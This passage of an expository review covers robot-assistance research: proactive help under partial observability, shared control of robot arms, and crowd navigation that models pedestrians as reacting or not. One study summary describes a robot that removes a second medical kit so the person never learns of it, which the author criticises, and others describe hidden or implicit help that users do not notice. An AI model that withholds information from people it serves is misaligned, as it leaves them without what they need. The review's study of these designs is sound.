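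If the robot repeats a successful favour, the person can come to rely on it. A nurse who finds the kit in room 6 every morning will start to look there first, although nobody has promised her that it will be there, and she will lose time on a day when the robot is out of order. The planner's conditions protect her plan during a single interruption, but they don't cover the habits she forms over several weeks.

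### Making sure that she sees the help

In *Planning for Proactive Assistance in Environments with Partial Observability*, Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2021) object that the earlier planner does not account for whether the person is aware of the help. They set three rules for a robot that helps without being asked: it must reduce the work she has to do, she must be able to recognize the reduction, and the whole interaction must take as little of her time and effort as possible.

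In the paper's example, the commander doesn't know where the kit is and would have to search every room. The robot has to deliver a fire extinguisher to room E. It puts the kit in the wagon with the extinguisher, shows her what the wagon contains, and leaves it in room E. She then goes straight there.

To plan this, the robot keeps a list of all the states of the building that she still considers possible. Whenever she sees something, the robot removes the states that don't fit what she saw. If the robot does something in another room and she can't observe it at all, the list stays the same. When the robot has finished, she makes a plan that will work in every state still on the list.

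The person in this model is only partly aware of the robot. She sees the open wagon and learns that it holds a kit, but she does not consider why the robot opened it or what the robot might do next.

The robot minimizes

α × k + (1 − α) × (her cost with help − her cost alone)

Here k is the number of steps the robot takes before she starts, and α sets how much her waiting counts compared with her work. The difference in the second bracket must be negative, and k must stay below a limit (15 in the tests). She must also be able to find the plan that takes her less work from her own beliefs.

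Kulkarni and colleagues search for such a plan with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which tries out many sequences of actions and spends most of its time on those that have done well so far. Each round goes as follows:

1. Choose a sequence of robot actions that has scored well or has had few trials, and add one more action to it.
2. Work out what she would believe after watching the whole sequence.
3. Use a standard planning program to find what she would then do.
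4. If she would reach her goal at a lower cost than alone, give the sequence a reward, minus a small amount for her waiting and her work. Otherwise, give it a penalty.
5. Pass the score back to every earlier action in the sequence.

After 7,000 to 11,000 rounds, the program searches the best branches for the final plan. On three rescue problems and three delivery problems, this took 2.5 to 4.5 minutes per problem and reduced the person's effort by 37.5 to 80 percent. In one rescue problem, she would have needed 15 actions alone. A 14-step joint plan reduced this to 3. When waiting counted for more, the program chose an 8-step joint plan that reduced it to 5.

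These savings are much larger than the 3 percent for silent help, but the two results are not comparable. Kulkarni and colleagues count only the human's effort. In their rescue problems, she also starts without knowing where the kit is, so a robot can save her a long search just by showing her, whereas the commander in Chakraborti and colleagues' work already knows where it is.

In two online studies, Kulkarni and colleagues tested whether people recognize the help. Participants saw illustrations of the robot at work in two versions that differed by one action. That action was showing the contents of the wagon in the first study and declaring that four of the rooms were empty in the second.

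| | First study (31 people) | Second study (27 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Thought the robot was helping, without the extra action | 6 | 6 |
| Thought so with the extra action | 25 | 24 |
| Ease of the task without it (7 = very easy) | 3.22 | 2.74 |
| Ease of the task with it | 5.96 | 5.55 |

I think this is good evidence that a helpful act often needs an explanation. The results probably overstate how well a display would work in a real building, because the participants had nothing else to do and saw both versions, which drew their attention to the difference. Kulkarni and colleagues don't address the case where the robot shows her the wagon and she isn't paying attention.

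In the second study, the person's task is to find all the medical kits on the floor, and there are two. The robot collects both, leaves one in room E and takes the other away, so she never learns that there was a second one. Kulkarni and colleagues count this as sparing her an unnecessary complication. It does shorten her search, but it also leaves her without a kit she may have needed.

### Steering a partner by moving

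Showing her the wagon or making an announcement takes an extra action. An agent can also convey what it knows by the way it does its own part of a task. Nakahashi and Yamada (2021), in *Balancing Performance and Human Autonomy with Implicit Guidance Agent*, tested this in a game where a person and an agent have to trap a moving target in a maze from two sides. There are two targets, and one is a better choice than the other, for example because the other has an escape route. This is hard for a person to see quickly, but the agent can calculate it. They compared three agents, which differ in what they assume about the person:

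- The *supportive* agent assumes that she has picked a target and won't change her mind, whatever it does. It works out which one she is after and helps her catch it.
- The *explicit guidance* agent shows her the best target and assumes that she will go for it.
- The *implicit guidance* agent assumes that she watches its moves, infers which target it is after, and switches to the same one.

The supportive agent treats the person's target as fixed, so it can't correct a bad choice. The implicit agent can, but it has to take a small detour. From its starting point, the middle path is the shortest way to both targets and doesn't indicate either one, while an upper and a lower path each point towards one of them.

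In the model, the person assumes that the agent chooses each move with a probability proportional to exp(5 × the value of the move), and each step lowers that value by 1. Suppose the upper path takes one extra step if the agent is heading for the upper target and two if it is heading for the lower one. If the lower path is the mirror image and she first thinks both targets equally likely, then when she sees the agent go up, she puts the odds that it is heading for the upper target at e⁵ to 1, or about 148 to 1, so a one-step detour is enough for her to infer the target.

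Nakahashi and Yamada recruited 100 adults in Japan and excluded three who failed simple test tasks. Each participant played five mazes with each agent, in random order, and rated each agent afterwards. Participants caught the best target significantly more often with either kind of guidance than with the supportive agent. Implicit and explicit guidance did not differ significantly, although nobody had told the participants that the agent's moves might be a hint.

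Participants also felt more strongly that they had the initiative with the implicit agent than with the explicit one. Nakahashi and Yamada asked them how easily they could tell which target the agent was after, and the three agents scored about the same. The researchers suggest that people do not recognize guidance as the agent's intention, which would mean that many participants followed the hint without realizing it was one.

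Some of this may be specific to the experiment. The explicit agent had a slightly busier screen, which Nakahashi and Yamada think made it harder to work with, and the feeling of initiative was measured with a single question. The agent also had only a few distinct paths to choose from. In an open room, a small detour would be much harder to interpret.

### Telling people that they are getting help

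A designer could also help people without their knowing it, and some experiments suggest that people like the result. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency during continuous action* describes an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which participants used two keys to steer a dot into a square. In one condition, the computer secretly prevented the dot from moving away from the square. Participants did better and felt more in control of the dot, even though the computer was overriding some of their key presses. Lusty's student dissertation, *Assistance in Games* (2026), reports that hidden help in a platform game improved players' experience and their opinion of their own skill.

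People who overestimate their skill may plan badly once the help stops, so it would be useful to know whether telling them about the help spoils its benefit. Depping, Mandryk and colleagues (2016) studied this in shooting games, where software can help weaker players aim, in *How Disclosing Skill Assistance Affects Play Experience in a Multiplayer First-Person Shooter*. The University of Saskatchewan's *Aim assist in the crosshairs* reports that Mandryk's laboratory unexpectedly found no negative effects when players knew that some of them had this help. *Towards Handicapping for Online Competitive Video Games*, a review of ten studies, similarly reports that disclosure did not reduce enjoyment, and that in several of the studies players who knew about the help felt more competent.

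People may react differently to help at work than in a game, where being helped reflects little on how good they are at their jobs. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked 761 working adults in the United States to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. Some read that they had asked ChatGPT or a colleague for help, and others read that the help had come unasked, for instance as a ChatGPT message that popped up while they were working. Unrequested help threatened people's sense of competence and independence more than help they had requested. It also made them less willing to accept the help or use it in future, and they expected less from it.

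In a second experiment with 571 people, Harari and Amir compared an AI that offers help and waits for an answer with one that goes ahead without waiting. People found both more threatening than help they had asked for, and asking first did not significantly reduce the threat. However, nobody in these experiments received actual help, and people might have felt differently about a message that saved them an hour.

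Under Kulkarni and colleagues' second rule, the robot makes sure a person recognizes its help. She then also learns that it thought she could use some, which gives her a reason to feel judged. The nurse who just finds a kit in room 6 doesn't have that reason.

How an agent presents its help may matter more than whether it reveals that help. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) compared two assistants that gave alerts during a task under time pressure. Participants rated the first helpful in 92.9 percent of scenes and the second in 83.8 percent, and they agreed more strongly that the first told them what they needed to know. Over 20 scenes, the first assistant's ratings held steady while the second's fell. However, participants found the task just as demanding and frustrating with the first assistant as with the second.

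*ProAgent* (2025) presents an assistant that uses sensor data to decide when to step in, and reports on a trial with 20 people, nine in ten of whom had never used anything like it. They preferred getting concrete information, such as arrival times and price comparisons, to being asked whether they needed help, which they often found an unnecessary interruption. This is weak evidence from a small trial, but it favours a robot that opens its wagon to show the commander the kit over one that stops her in the hallway to ask if she wants help.

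## Shared control of a robot with a user modelled as working alone

Someone who can't use her own arms may need a robot arm to pick up a cup, whereas the nurse could have treated her patient without the robot's help. The user usually steers the arm with a joystick. In *shared control*, or *shared autonomy*, a program infers her goal from her steering and adds its own movements. Engineers have built such systems for robot arms, wheelchairs, surgical instruments and machines at remote sites.

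The extra movements are useful because an arm is tedious to steer. Its hand can move in three directions and turn in three ways, but an ordinary joystick controls only two of these six movements at a time, so the user has to keep switching between them. Many systems help only once they can predict her goal with confidence, and on a crowded table she may have done most of the work by then.

### Helping before the goal is clear

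*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) proposed a method that can start helping immediately and assumes that the user steers towards one fixed goal "without knowledge of assistance". A longer version, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017), restates this as the assumption that the user, in choosing her actions, "does not model any actions that the robot might take". The paper doesn't claim that real users are unaware of the assistance, and in one of the experiments participants knew from the start that the robot might help or take over.

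The method resembles Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal model, but the robot and the user now move the same arm. Up to 50 times a second, the program does the following:

1. For each goal, it works out how likely a person working alone would be to give the command that the user has just given.
2. It updates the probability of each goal by Bayes' rule.
3. For each movement the robot could add, it works out the remaining cost of reaching each goal, averages these costs using the probabilities from step 2, and picks the movement with the lowest average.

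Steps 1 and 2 work as in the hidden-goal model. In the program's model, the probability that someone working alone gives a command falls exponentially as the command's cost to her rises. This assumption comes from a form of inverse reinforcement learning.

*Hindsight optimization* is a shortcut in step 3. The program calculates the remaining costs as if it would learn her goal immediately after the next movement, so the robot never moves just to find out what she wants. Javdani and colleagues consider this acceptable because she reveals her goal anyway as she steers, and because people find it frustrating when a machine keeps testing them. In their experiments, the program inferred her goal as if there were no robot, but in step 3 it also assumed that she would let go of the joystick and leave the rest to the robot.

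Suppose a cup and a bottle stand four steps in front of the robot's hand, the cup three steps to the left and the bottle three to the right. The hand can move forward, back, left or right, and each step costs 1. The user's goal is equally likely to be either object, and she chooses each move with probability proportional to exp(−steps remaining to her goal after the move).

She pushes right. Someone who wants the bottle would do this 44 percent of the time, and someone who wants the cup 6 percent. The odds in favor of the bottle are now e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, so its probability rises from 50 to 88 percent. Her push has moved the hand one step to the right, and the robot can add a step of its own:

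| Robot adds | Steps left to the bottle | Steps left to the cup | Expected steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 5 | 7 | 5.24 |
| Right | 5 | 9 | 5.48 |
| Left | 7 | 7 | 7.00 |
| Back | 7 | 9 | 7.24 |

The robot moves forward because that helps whether she wants the bottle or the cup. A step to the right would help just as much if she wants the bottle, but not if she wants the cup. For the same reason, the robot could have moved forward before she touched the joystick.

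The update in step 2 uses only her commands, not where the hand goes. Otherwise the robot's own movements towards the bottle would count as evidence that she wanted it, and the program would keep raising the probability of its first guess.

### Faster, but not always more popular

In the 2015 study, ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to steer a robot arm to a canteen, a block and a cup. They tried the new method and an older method called *blending*, which predicts a single goal and mixes the robot's movements with the user's according to its confidence in that prediction. They were significantly faster and moved the joysticks significantly less with the new method.

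However, the participants didn't prefer the new method. On a scale from 1 (preferred blending) to 7 (preferred the new method), their average rating was 2.9, although with so few people the difference from a neutral 4 was not statistically significant. They felt more in control with blending. One participant got faster with practice but said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own".

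The longer paper adds a harder task. Eating is one of the most important uses of an assistive arm, but owners said in interviews that they rarely try it because it takes too much effort. Javdani and colleagues asked 23 able-bodied people to position a fork above one of three bites of food, using a two-way joystick and a button to switch between movements. Each person made five attempts with each of four methods: steering without help, blending, the new method, and a robot that did everything itself, including choosing the bite.

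This time the new method was more popular than blending. Participants were also faster and succeeded more often with it than with blending or without help. Eight of the 22 people in the analysis never needed the button. Blending was no faster than steering without help, because its estimate of the goal was too uncertain for it to assist for 69 percent of the time. The estimate took 29.4 seconds on average to become certain enough, and by then users had already done the hardest part, turning the fork to point downwards.

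The fully automatic robot was fastest, but participants tended to rank it below steering without help. Many disliked having no choice of food, including one who had wanted the marshmallow.

In a third experiment, 28 people tied ribbons around boxes while a robot stamped the boxes. The new method kept predicting which box the person would go to next, while the comparison system stopped watching once it had chosen a box. With the new method, people spent less time waiting and their hands were less often within 8 centimeters of the robot's. The effect on total time was mixed. The comparison system was able to use better software for planning its movements.

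### When the user reacts to the robot

The inference goes wrong when the user's commands are partly a response to the robot. In the example with the cup and the bottle, the user has pushed right once, and the robot puts the probability that she wants the bottle at 88 percent. She lets go of the joystick, and the robot moves the hand forward until it is level with the two objects, then right, next to the bottle. She does want the bottle, but she had meant to turn the hand first, and now it is about to knock the bottle over. She pulls left to stop it.

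A person working alone would have little reason to pull left here if she wanted the bottle, since the hand would only be there because she had steered it there. The program therefore counts the pull as evidence for the cup:

| What happens | Probability of the bottle |
|---|---|
| At the start | 50% |
| She pushes right | 88% |
| She lets go and the robot moves the hand next to the bottle | 88% |
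| She pulls left | 50% |
| She pulls left again | 12% |

The robot then moves toward the cup. If she pulls harder to hold it back, she will have to pull to the right this time, and the program will interpret that correctly. So the mistake need not last long, but she is now working against the robot when she could have been turning the hand.

Doing nothing can mislead the program too. In Javdani and colleagues' experiments, each moment costs less when the hand is close to an object, because users slow down there to line it up. Letting go of the joystick far from any object therefore gives the program no information, but letting go close to one counts as evidence that she wants it. If a moment next to the cup costs half as much as one further away, each step she waits there multiplies the odds in favor of the cup by e^0.5, or about 1.65. Four such steps would raise a probability of 88 percent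 to 98. If the robot brought the hand there while she was trying to work out what it was doing, her waiting makes the program more confident that she wants the cup, even though she isn't touching the joystick.

Leaving the robot's movements out of the update stops the program from treating them as her choices, but it can still misread what she does in response to them.

Real users reacted in both ways. In the grasping study, some who liked the new method let the robot do most of the work and gave only enough input to direct it to the right object. One never steered along one axis in any of three attempts, because the robot always moved that way unprompted. Some who preferred blending often steered against the robot. In the food task, users tried to correct small errors in where the camera had located a bite, but the program kept moving the fork back to the wrong place. These reactions did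 not cancel out the gains in speed, perhaps because users are unlikely to stay confused for long with only three objects on the table. At the end of the 2015 paper, Javdani and colleagues acknowledged that their model assumes users do not adapt to the assistance, and said they hoped to drop this assumption.

### A user who may switch to the robot's goal

Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, allowed for one kind of reaction. They also questioned whether the user always picks the right goal. She might, for instance, reach for a bottle that is too heavy for the arm when the robot has information that another bottle would be better.

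The *bounded-memory adaptation model* assumes that the user remembers only the robot's last k moves. She infers from these which goal the robot is heading for, then switches to that goal with probability α, her *adaptability*, or keeps her own with probability 1 − α. The program is not given her goal or α, so it estimates both from her joystick commands.

In the experiment, k was 1 and α could be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Suppose that these values start out equally likely, that the user's commands leave no doubt about her goal, and that the robot moves towards a different goal. If she follows the robot, the probability of each value of α becomes proportional to that value, and the mean of α rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If she insists on her own goal, the mean falls to 0.25.

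The user's joystick does not move the arm directly in this model, so a robot rewarded only for the task would ignore her. Nikolaidis and colleagues prevented this with a penalty of 0.32 for each step on which the robot appears to be heading for a different goal from hers. The better goal was worth 11 and the other 10. If the user's adaptability is α, a robot that keeps heading for the better goal on a long journey will face an average of 1/α steps of disagreement before she switches. Ignoring discounting and any doubt about where the robot is heading, the expected penalty is 0.32/α and the gain is 1, so the robot should persist if α is above 0.32. It should give in to a user with an adaptability of 0.25 but not to one with 0.5.

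In simulations, even completely stubborn users sometimes ended up at the robot's goal. They steered straight ahead at first, and by the time the program detected that they wouldn't switch goals, the arm was already close to the robot's goal.

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the model with 51 people who used an arm to clear two bottles from a table. Each chose which bottle to take first, and the experimenters then declared the other one the better choice. Every participant did the task three times with one of three robots:

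| Robot | What participants did | Trust in the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Always went to the better bottle | their commands made no difference | lowest |
| Estimated their adaptability | 12 of 16 switched at least once, 9 of 16 on the last attempt | 3.94 out of 5 |
| Followed their preference | 2 of 17 switched | highest, but not significantly higher than 3.94 |

Participants reached the better bottle significantly more often with the adaptive robot than with the one that obeyed them, and trusted it significantly more than the one that ignored them. Part of the difference in trust may be due to the instructions. The experimenters warned the groups with the adaptive and obedient robots that the robot might not follow their commands, but apparently did not warn the group whose commands it always ignored. With only 16 or 17 people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest loss of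 trust in the adaptive robot compared with the obedient one.

The bottles stood in symmetrical positions, and one was better only because the experimenters had defined it that way in the program. Most people still followed the robot at least once. This makes the model useful when the robot's choice is actually better, but people might follow the robot just as readily when it is wrong.

The model also cannot represent the woman who pulled back to save the bottle. The robot was already heading for her goal, so she had nothing to switch to. Her pull to the left would still count as evidence that she wanted the cup and, because she seemed to resist the robot, that she was stubborn. Javdani and colleagues describe a model with adaptable users as more general than theirs but intractable for an arm that can move continuously, whereas the table-clearing task had only 520 states.

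### How help affects the sense of control

The participant who disliked a robot with a mind of its own had lost some of their *sense of agency*, psychologists' term for the experience of causing events through one's own actions. In 2015, researchers mostly treated such complaints as a surprising survey result. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) studied them in an experiment in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*.

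They had 24 people steer an arm with different amounts of help. The direction of movement was a mixture:

executed command = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × user's command

Here α is the robot's share of control, not the user's adaptability. The user steered alone when α was 0, and at 1 the robot chose the direction but moved only while the user was using the joystick. As α rose, the hand took a shorter path, but users felt less that they were causing its movements. Their ratings of this feeling correlated with path length at 0.52.

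The program was heading for the right object throughout, so a better guess about the goal would not have prevented the loss. In Wen and colleagues' dot experiment, by contrast, participants felt more in control when a computer secretly blocked their mistakes. The results may differ partly because Collier and colleagues' robot changed the direction of correct commands as well as incorrect ones. Collier and colleagues note that studies of automation have found both increases and decreases in the feeling of control.

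In a second part, participants could set the robot's share of control with a dial. The average setting was at or close to 0.5 in 54 percent of the 192 attempts, and in two thirds of the attempts the participant did not change the dial during the attempt. Because the dial started at 0.5, these results are weak evidence of what people wanted. They may have been too busy steering to use it.

Collier and colleagues propose measuring the angle between the direction the user commands and the direction the robot's hand moves, which a program could calculate while the arm is moving. If the user pushes right and the robot pushes forward, the angle is 18 degrees when the robot has a quarter of the control and 45 degrees when it has half. Users had a weaker sense of agency when the angle was larger. A program could reduce its assistance when the angle grew, which would also have helped the users who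 were trying to correct the fork.

The participants came from the general public, and Collier and colleagues warn that people with disabilities may experience control differently. They cite a three-week study by Kim and colleagues in which people with spinal cord injuries compared manual steering with a fully automatic arm. The automatic arm took much less effort, but participants were more satisfied on average with manual steering.

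### Showing the user what the robot has inferred

Nikolaidis and colleagues changed the model of the user, while two systems from 2026 keep a simpler model and change what the user can find out about the robot's guess.

In hindsight optimization, the robot moved forward in the example because this helped with both objects. The same movement told the user nothing about which one it was helping her to reach. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, have the robot choose movements that make its guess obvious. With the bottle as the most likely goal and the cup as the alternative, each movement's score is

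λ × [log P(movement | bottle) − log P(movement | cup)] − distance left to the bottle

P is the probability that a person steering alone would choose the movement if she had that goal, and λ is the weight on being clear. After her first push to the right, a step forward and a step to the right both leave the hand 5 steps from the bottle. The bracket is 0 for the step forward and 2 for the step to the right, so the robot moves right for any λ above 0. Moving right does not hedge against her wanting the cup, but it lets her tell at once whether the robot has guessed correctly. If it has, she can let go and the robot will finish the movement.

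Liu and colleagues first tried this on a screen, where 20 people steered a dot towards one of two targets close together. Halfway there, the program paused and participants said which target they thought it had inferred. With ordinary assistance, they were right 54 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. With a moderate weight on clarity, they were right 96 percent of the time. A higher weight raised this to 99 percent, but some participants found the movements too assertive.

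Another 15 people then used a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 centimeters apart. On average, the clearer movements reduced their joystick input by 27 percent and raised their rating of how intuitive the robot was from 5.1 to 8.3 out of 10. The task took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9, because the robot's hand no longer took the shortest path.

The robot in this study relies on the user to watch it and respond, but the program that infers her goal still assumes that she steers as she would alone. This assumption is compatible with her responding to the robot as long as she does so by letting go or by steering towards what she wants. Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the program infers the wrong goal with high confidence, and they point out that the robot's clear, forceful movements could then make the mistake harder for her to overcome.

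A screen can show the robot's guess about the user's goal without a detour. In Belsare, Karimi and colleagues' (2026) *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, 25 people used a robot arm to put groceries on a shelf and to sort recycling. Depending on the condition, a tablet drew a box around the inferred object, a tablet showed the program's confidence in every object, or a voice gave similar information through headphones. Every condition used the same program to infer the goal.

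With any of the four displays, the program's guess matched the user's goal more of the time and changed less often than with no display. The program was the same with or without a display, so the improvement must have come from how people steered. They could see when the guess was wrong and correct it, much as the teachers on the colored grid walked in a way that made the rules easier to infer. Reacting to the robot made users easier to understand, even though the program still treated them as working alone.

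The type of display made no significant difference to how well the guess matched the goal, but people had clear preferences. In the shelf task, 52 percent preferred the tablet with all the confidence figures. In the recycling task, which involved more clutter, 48 percent preferred the single box and 16 percent preferred the full figures. Hardly anyone liked hearing percentages read out while they were steering. Trust rose significantly only with the single box in the recycling task, from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7.

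Belsare and colleagues recruited their participants on a university campus and left tests with people who have motor impairments for later work. A short spoken cue may work better for someone who cannot keep looking back and forth between a tablet and the food on her fork. A few of the students preferred the spoken cue because it let them avoid looking back and forth.

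## Robots and cars among people modelled as not reacting

The user of a robot arm wants the arm to move and keeps an eye on it. A delivery robot crossing a station hall moves among strangers who have their own errands and may never look at it. Designers usually split its task into two stages:

1. Predict where each person will be over the next few seconds, based on how she has moved so far.
2. Find a path to the robot's goal that stays clear of all the predicted positions.

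The robot takes the first step of that path, looks around again and repeats both stages. Research on robots among people goes back to the museum-guide robots of the 1990s, and *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017) reports that nearly every study before 2010 used this design.

The first stage produces a *non-reactive model*, a prediction of people's movements that stays the same whatever the robot does. In the simplest version, everyone keeps walking in a straight line at their current speed. Better versions account for people's destinations and how they avoid each other, but they still predict paths only from the robot's observations so far, without using its plan. If the robot considers driving straight at someone, the model predicts that the person will walk into it.

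Modelling people as not reacting leaves only one decision-maker, as in the off-switch game with an unaware person. This causes problems when the hall is crowded.

### How a robot freezes in a crowd

When a crowd is complex enough, a two-stage planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary maneuvers. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) called this the *freezing robot problem*. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) points out that a usable path typically still exists.

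Suppose two people stand 1.4 meters apart and the robot needs 0.8 meters to pass between them. The robot doesn't know whether they will move, so for each second it looks ahead, it allows for each of them drifting 0.2 meters into the gap. The part of the gap that it can rely on shrinks by 0.4 meters per second:

| Seconds ahead | Gap the robot can rely on |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 m |
| 1 | 1.0 m |
| 1.5 | 0.8 m |
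| 2 | 0.6 m |
| 3 | 0.2 m |

The robot finds no safe passage between the two people more than 1.5 seconds ahead. If it is 3 meters away and moves at 1 meter per second, it would reach them in 3 seconds, when it can count on a gap of only 0.2 meters, so it stays where it is. Three seconds later, the people may still be standing 1.4 meters apart, but the robot is still 3 meters away and again finds no safe passage.

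Some researchers tried to solve this problem by predicting people's movements more accurately, using detailed models of how individuals walk. Others kept the uncertainty at a low, constant value, hoping that the robot could correct its plan once it got close. In the example, with no uncertainty, the gap stays at 1.4 meters and the robot drives through.

Trautman and Krause nevertheless concluded that neither the individual predictions nor their uncertainty has much to do with freezing. In a denser crowd, people might be only 0.6 meters apart. Even a perfect forecast of where they would go without the robot would then show no gap wide enough for a robot that needs 0.8 meters. A pedestrian as wide as the robot would get through because the people on either side would each shift 10 centimeters to let her pass. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) likewise says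 that a robot without a model of how people and robots make room for each other can freeze even if it has everyone else's exact path.

### Trials in a cafeteria

Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, compared planners with and without such a model in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. Their cooperative planner assigns a probability to every combination of paths, including the robot's own:

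P(all paths) ∝ (each path's probability on its own, multiplied together) × (1 − α × exp(−d / 2h²), multiplied over every pair and every moment)

Here d is the distance between the members of a pair, α sets how strongly they avoid each other, and h sets the safety margin. The second factor is close to 1 when they are far apart and falls to 1 − α when they are in the same spot. The robot finds the most probable combination and follows its part.

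Suppose the robot meets a woman head-on in a narrow passage. On her own, she would walk straight on with a probability of 0.7 and move over a little with a probability of 0.3. For the robot, the figures are 0.6 for going straight on, 0.3 for moving over and 0.1 for pulling in to wait. Let the second factor be 0.01 if both go straight on, 0.25 if only one moves over, and 0.9 if both do or if the robot waits. The products are:

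| | She walks straight on | She moves over |
|---|---|---|
| Robot goes straight on | 0.004 | 0.045 |
| Robot moves over | 0.053 | 0.081 |
| Robot waits | 0.063 | 0.027 |

The most probable combination has both of them moving over, so the robot moves over and expects her to do the same. A two-stage planner first picks her most likely path, so it uses only the left-hand column, where waiting is best.

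In the cafeteria, the robot had to travel 6 meters through a 20-square-meter area between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain. Ceiling cameras tracked the customers. An operator stopped the robot if it came within a meter of someone and neither was doing anything to avoid a collision, and the researchers counted that run as unsafe.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Non-cooperative | 126 | 63% |
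| Cooperative, with one known goal per person | 89 | 28% |
| Cooperative, with several possible goals per person | 108 | 19% |

The non-cooperative planner predicted each person's path with the more detailed model, which allowed for several possible goals. The simpler cooperative planner used a cruder model and was still more than twice as safe. This is good evidence for Trautman and Krause's claim that forecasting individuals more accurately does not keep a robot from freezing.

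Trautman and colleagues say the non-cooperative planner "believes itself invisible". It rarely found a way through the middle of the crowd, so it crept along the walls, where the robot could not steer precisely enough. It was unsafe in more than half of the runs once there were 0.3 people per square meter. The better cooperative planner was unsafe in fewer than 30 percent of runs up to a density of 0.65. Above 0.8, when people stood almost shoulder to shoulder, every planner failed consistently.

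The team also tested a planner that could only drive straight ahead and slow down. It was safe by design, but in crowds of more than 0.55 people per square meter, it stopped moving forward and waited for the crowd to thin out.

The non-cooperative planner's assumption that people don't react to the robot was nearly true at first. The original robot was a low platform with a laptop on top and a camera at a height of 3 feet, and hardly anyone in a crowd noticed it. The team then made it the size of a human torso and added a sun hat and a tablet for a face. Some of the cooperative planner's success is therefore due to the robot's new appearance, since people can only make room for a robot they have seen.

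Other factors also make the exact percentages less reliable. Signs at the doors announced the robot, and the operator had to walk within a few meters of it, which probably influenced the crowd. People also did not always cooperate as the model assumes. In one run, a customer kept moving to stay in front of the robot as it turned on the spot to look for a way out.

### Robots that are invisible on purpose

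Many robots now learn to move through crowds by trial and error in a simulator. Developers often make the robot invisible to the simulated pedestrians, who avoid each other but not the robot.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, used this as a clean test of whether a robot can anticipate people's movements, much as Garber and colleagues used the unaware person as a control. If nobody gives way, the robot's success is all its own work. They ran 500 tests with an invisible robot and 500 with a visible one:

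| Method | People ignore the robot: success / collision | People avoid the robot: success / collision |
|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 43% / 57% | 99% / 0% |
| CADRL | 78% / 22% | 94% / 3% |
| LSTM-RL | 95% / 3% | 98% / 2% |
| Chen and colleagues' full method | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

ORCA is a fixed rule under which each party makes half of the movement needed to avoid the other. If two walkers need 0.6 meters of clearance, each steps aside by 0.3 meters. When the person doesn't see the robot, she keeps walking straight and the robot ends up 0.3 meters short of the clearance it needs. The other three methods are learned. CADRL handles people one at a time, while Chen and colleagues' method handles everyone at once and also models how people affect each other.

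Chen and colleagues' robot took about 10.5 seconds to reach its goal whether or not people could see it, so being ignored doesn't seem to have slowed it. But in the invisible setting they also removed the penalty for coming uncomfortably close to people, so the robot could take tighter paths around them.

Liu, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Structural-RNN for Robot Crowd Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made the robot invisible for a different reason, which was to keep it from learning to force everyone else to yield. Their robot earns 10 points for reaching its goal and loses 20 for a collision. At each time step it spends within 0.25 meters of someone, it also loses 2.5 points for every meter it is inside that limit, so it loses half a point per time step at 5 centimeters. If pedestrians always jump aside, a robot that drives straight at them never loses the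 20 points, and it would have to spend 20 time steps at 5 centimeters to lose the 10 points it earns for arriving. If people don't react, the same behavior ends in a collision.

A designer might not want a robot that makes people step aside, even if everyone were sure to notice it and do so. This motive is separate from caution about people who fail to notice the robot. The reward doesn't account for the inconvenience of stepping aside, and making the robot invisible to the simulated people compensates for that. The designer could instead penalize the robot for making people change course, but she would then need simulated people who react realistically.

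Liu and colleagues list the invisible setting as a limitation of their work, because real pedestrians and robots affect each other. They add that they have no good way to measure how considerate the robot is in a simulator where it has no effect on people. In the later *Intention Aware Robot Crowd Navigation with Attention-Based Interaction Graph* (2022), Liu, Chang and colleagues had the robot predict people's paths several steps ahead and trained it to keep out of them. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) also uses the invisible setting, again to stop the robot from learning to push people aside.

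A robot that trains this way doesn't have to freeze. In Liu and colleagues' 2020 tests with groups of people, robots following fixed rules such as ORCA often ran out of time, while the trained robot usually found a way around the people. But their most crowded scene had only 20 people in a 12-by-12-meter space, or 0.14 per square meter. The cafeteria planner that ignored cooperation had serious problems at about twice that density, so these simulations don't show whether the trained robot would cope with a lunchtime crowd.

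### What caution costs

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, measured what happens when the assumption made in training is wrong. They trained robots in both settings and tested each of them in both, with 3,750 simulated runs for every combination. The robot reached its goal in the following share of runs:

| | People ignore the robot | People avoid the robot |
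|---|---|---|
| Trained while invisible | 96.9% | 99.9% |
| Trained while visible | 50.5% | 99.1% |

A robot that had learned to rely on people stepping aside collided in almost half of the runs when they didn't. Wrongly assuming that people wouldn't step aside did no harm here, because the robot trained on that assumption succeeded slightly more often when they did. The designer therefore doesn't need to estimate how many people will be looking at their phones, since training with the robot invisible to people gives the better success rate in either case. In Milli and Dragan's grass example, by contrast, which robot was better depended on how many people teach.

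What the robot loses is time. Yao and colleagues' robot draws a circle around each position it predicts for a person and pays a cost for entering it. The size of the circle depends on how wrong recent predictions have been:

new radius = old radius + γ × (1 if the last error was larger than the radius, otherwise 0) − γ × 0.1

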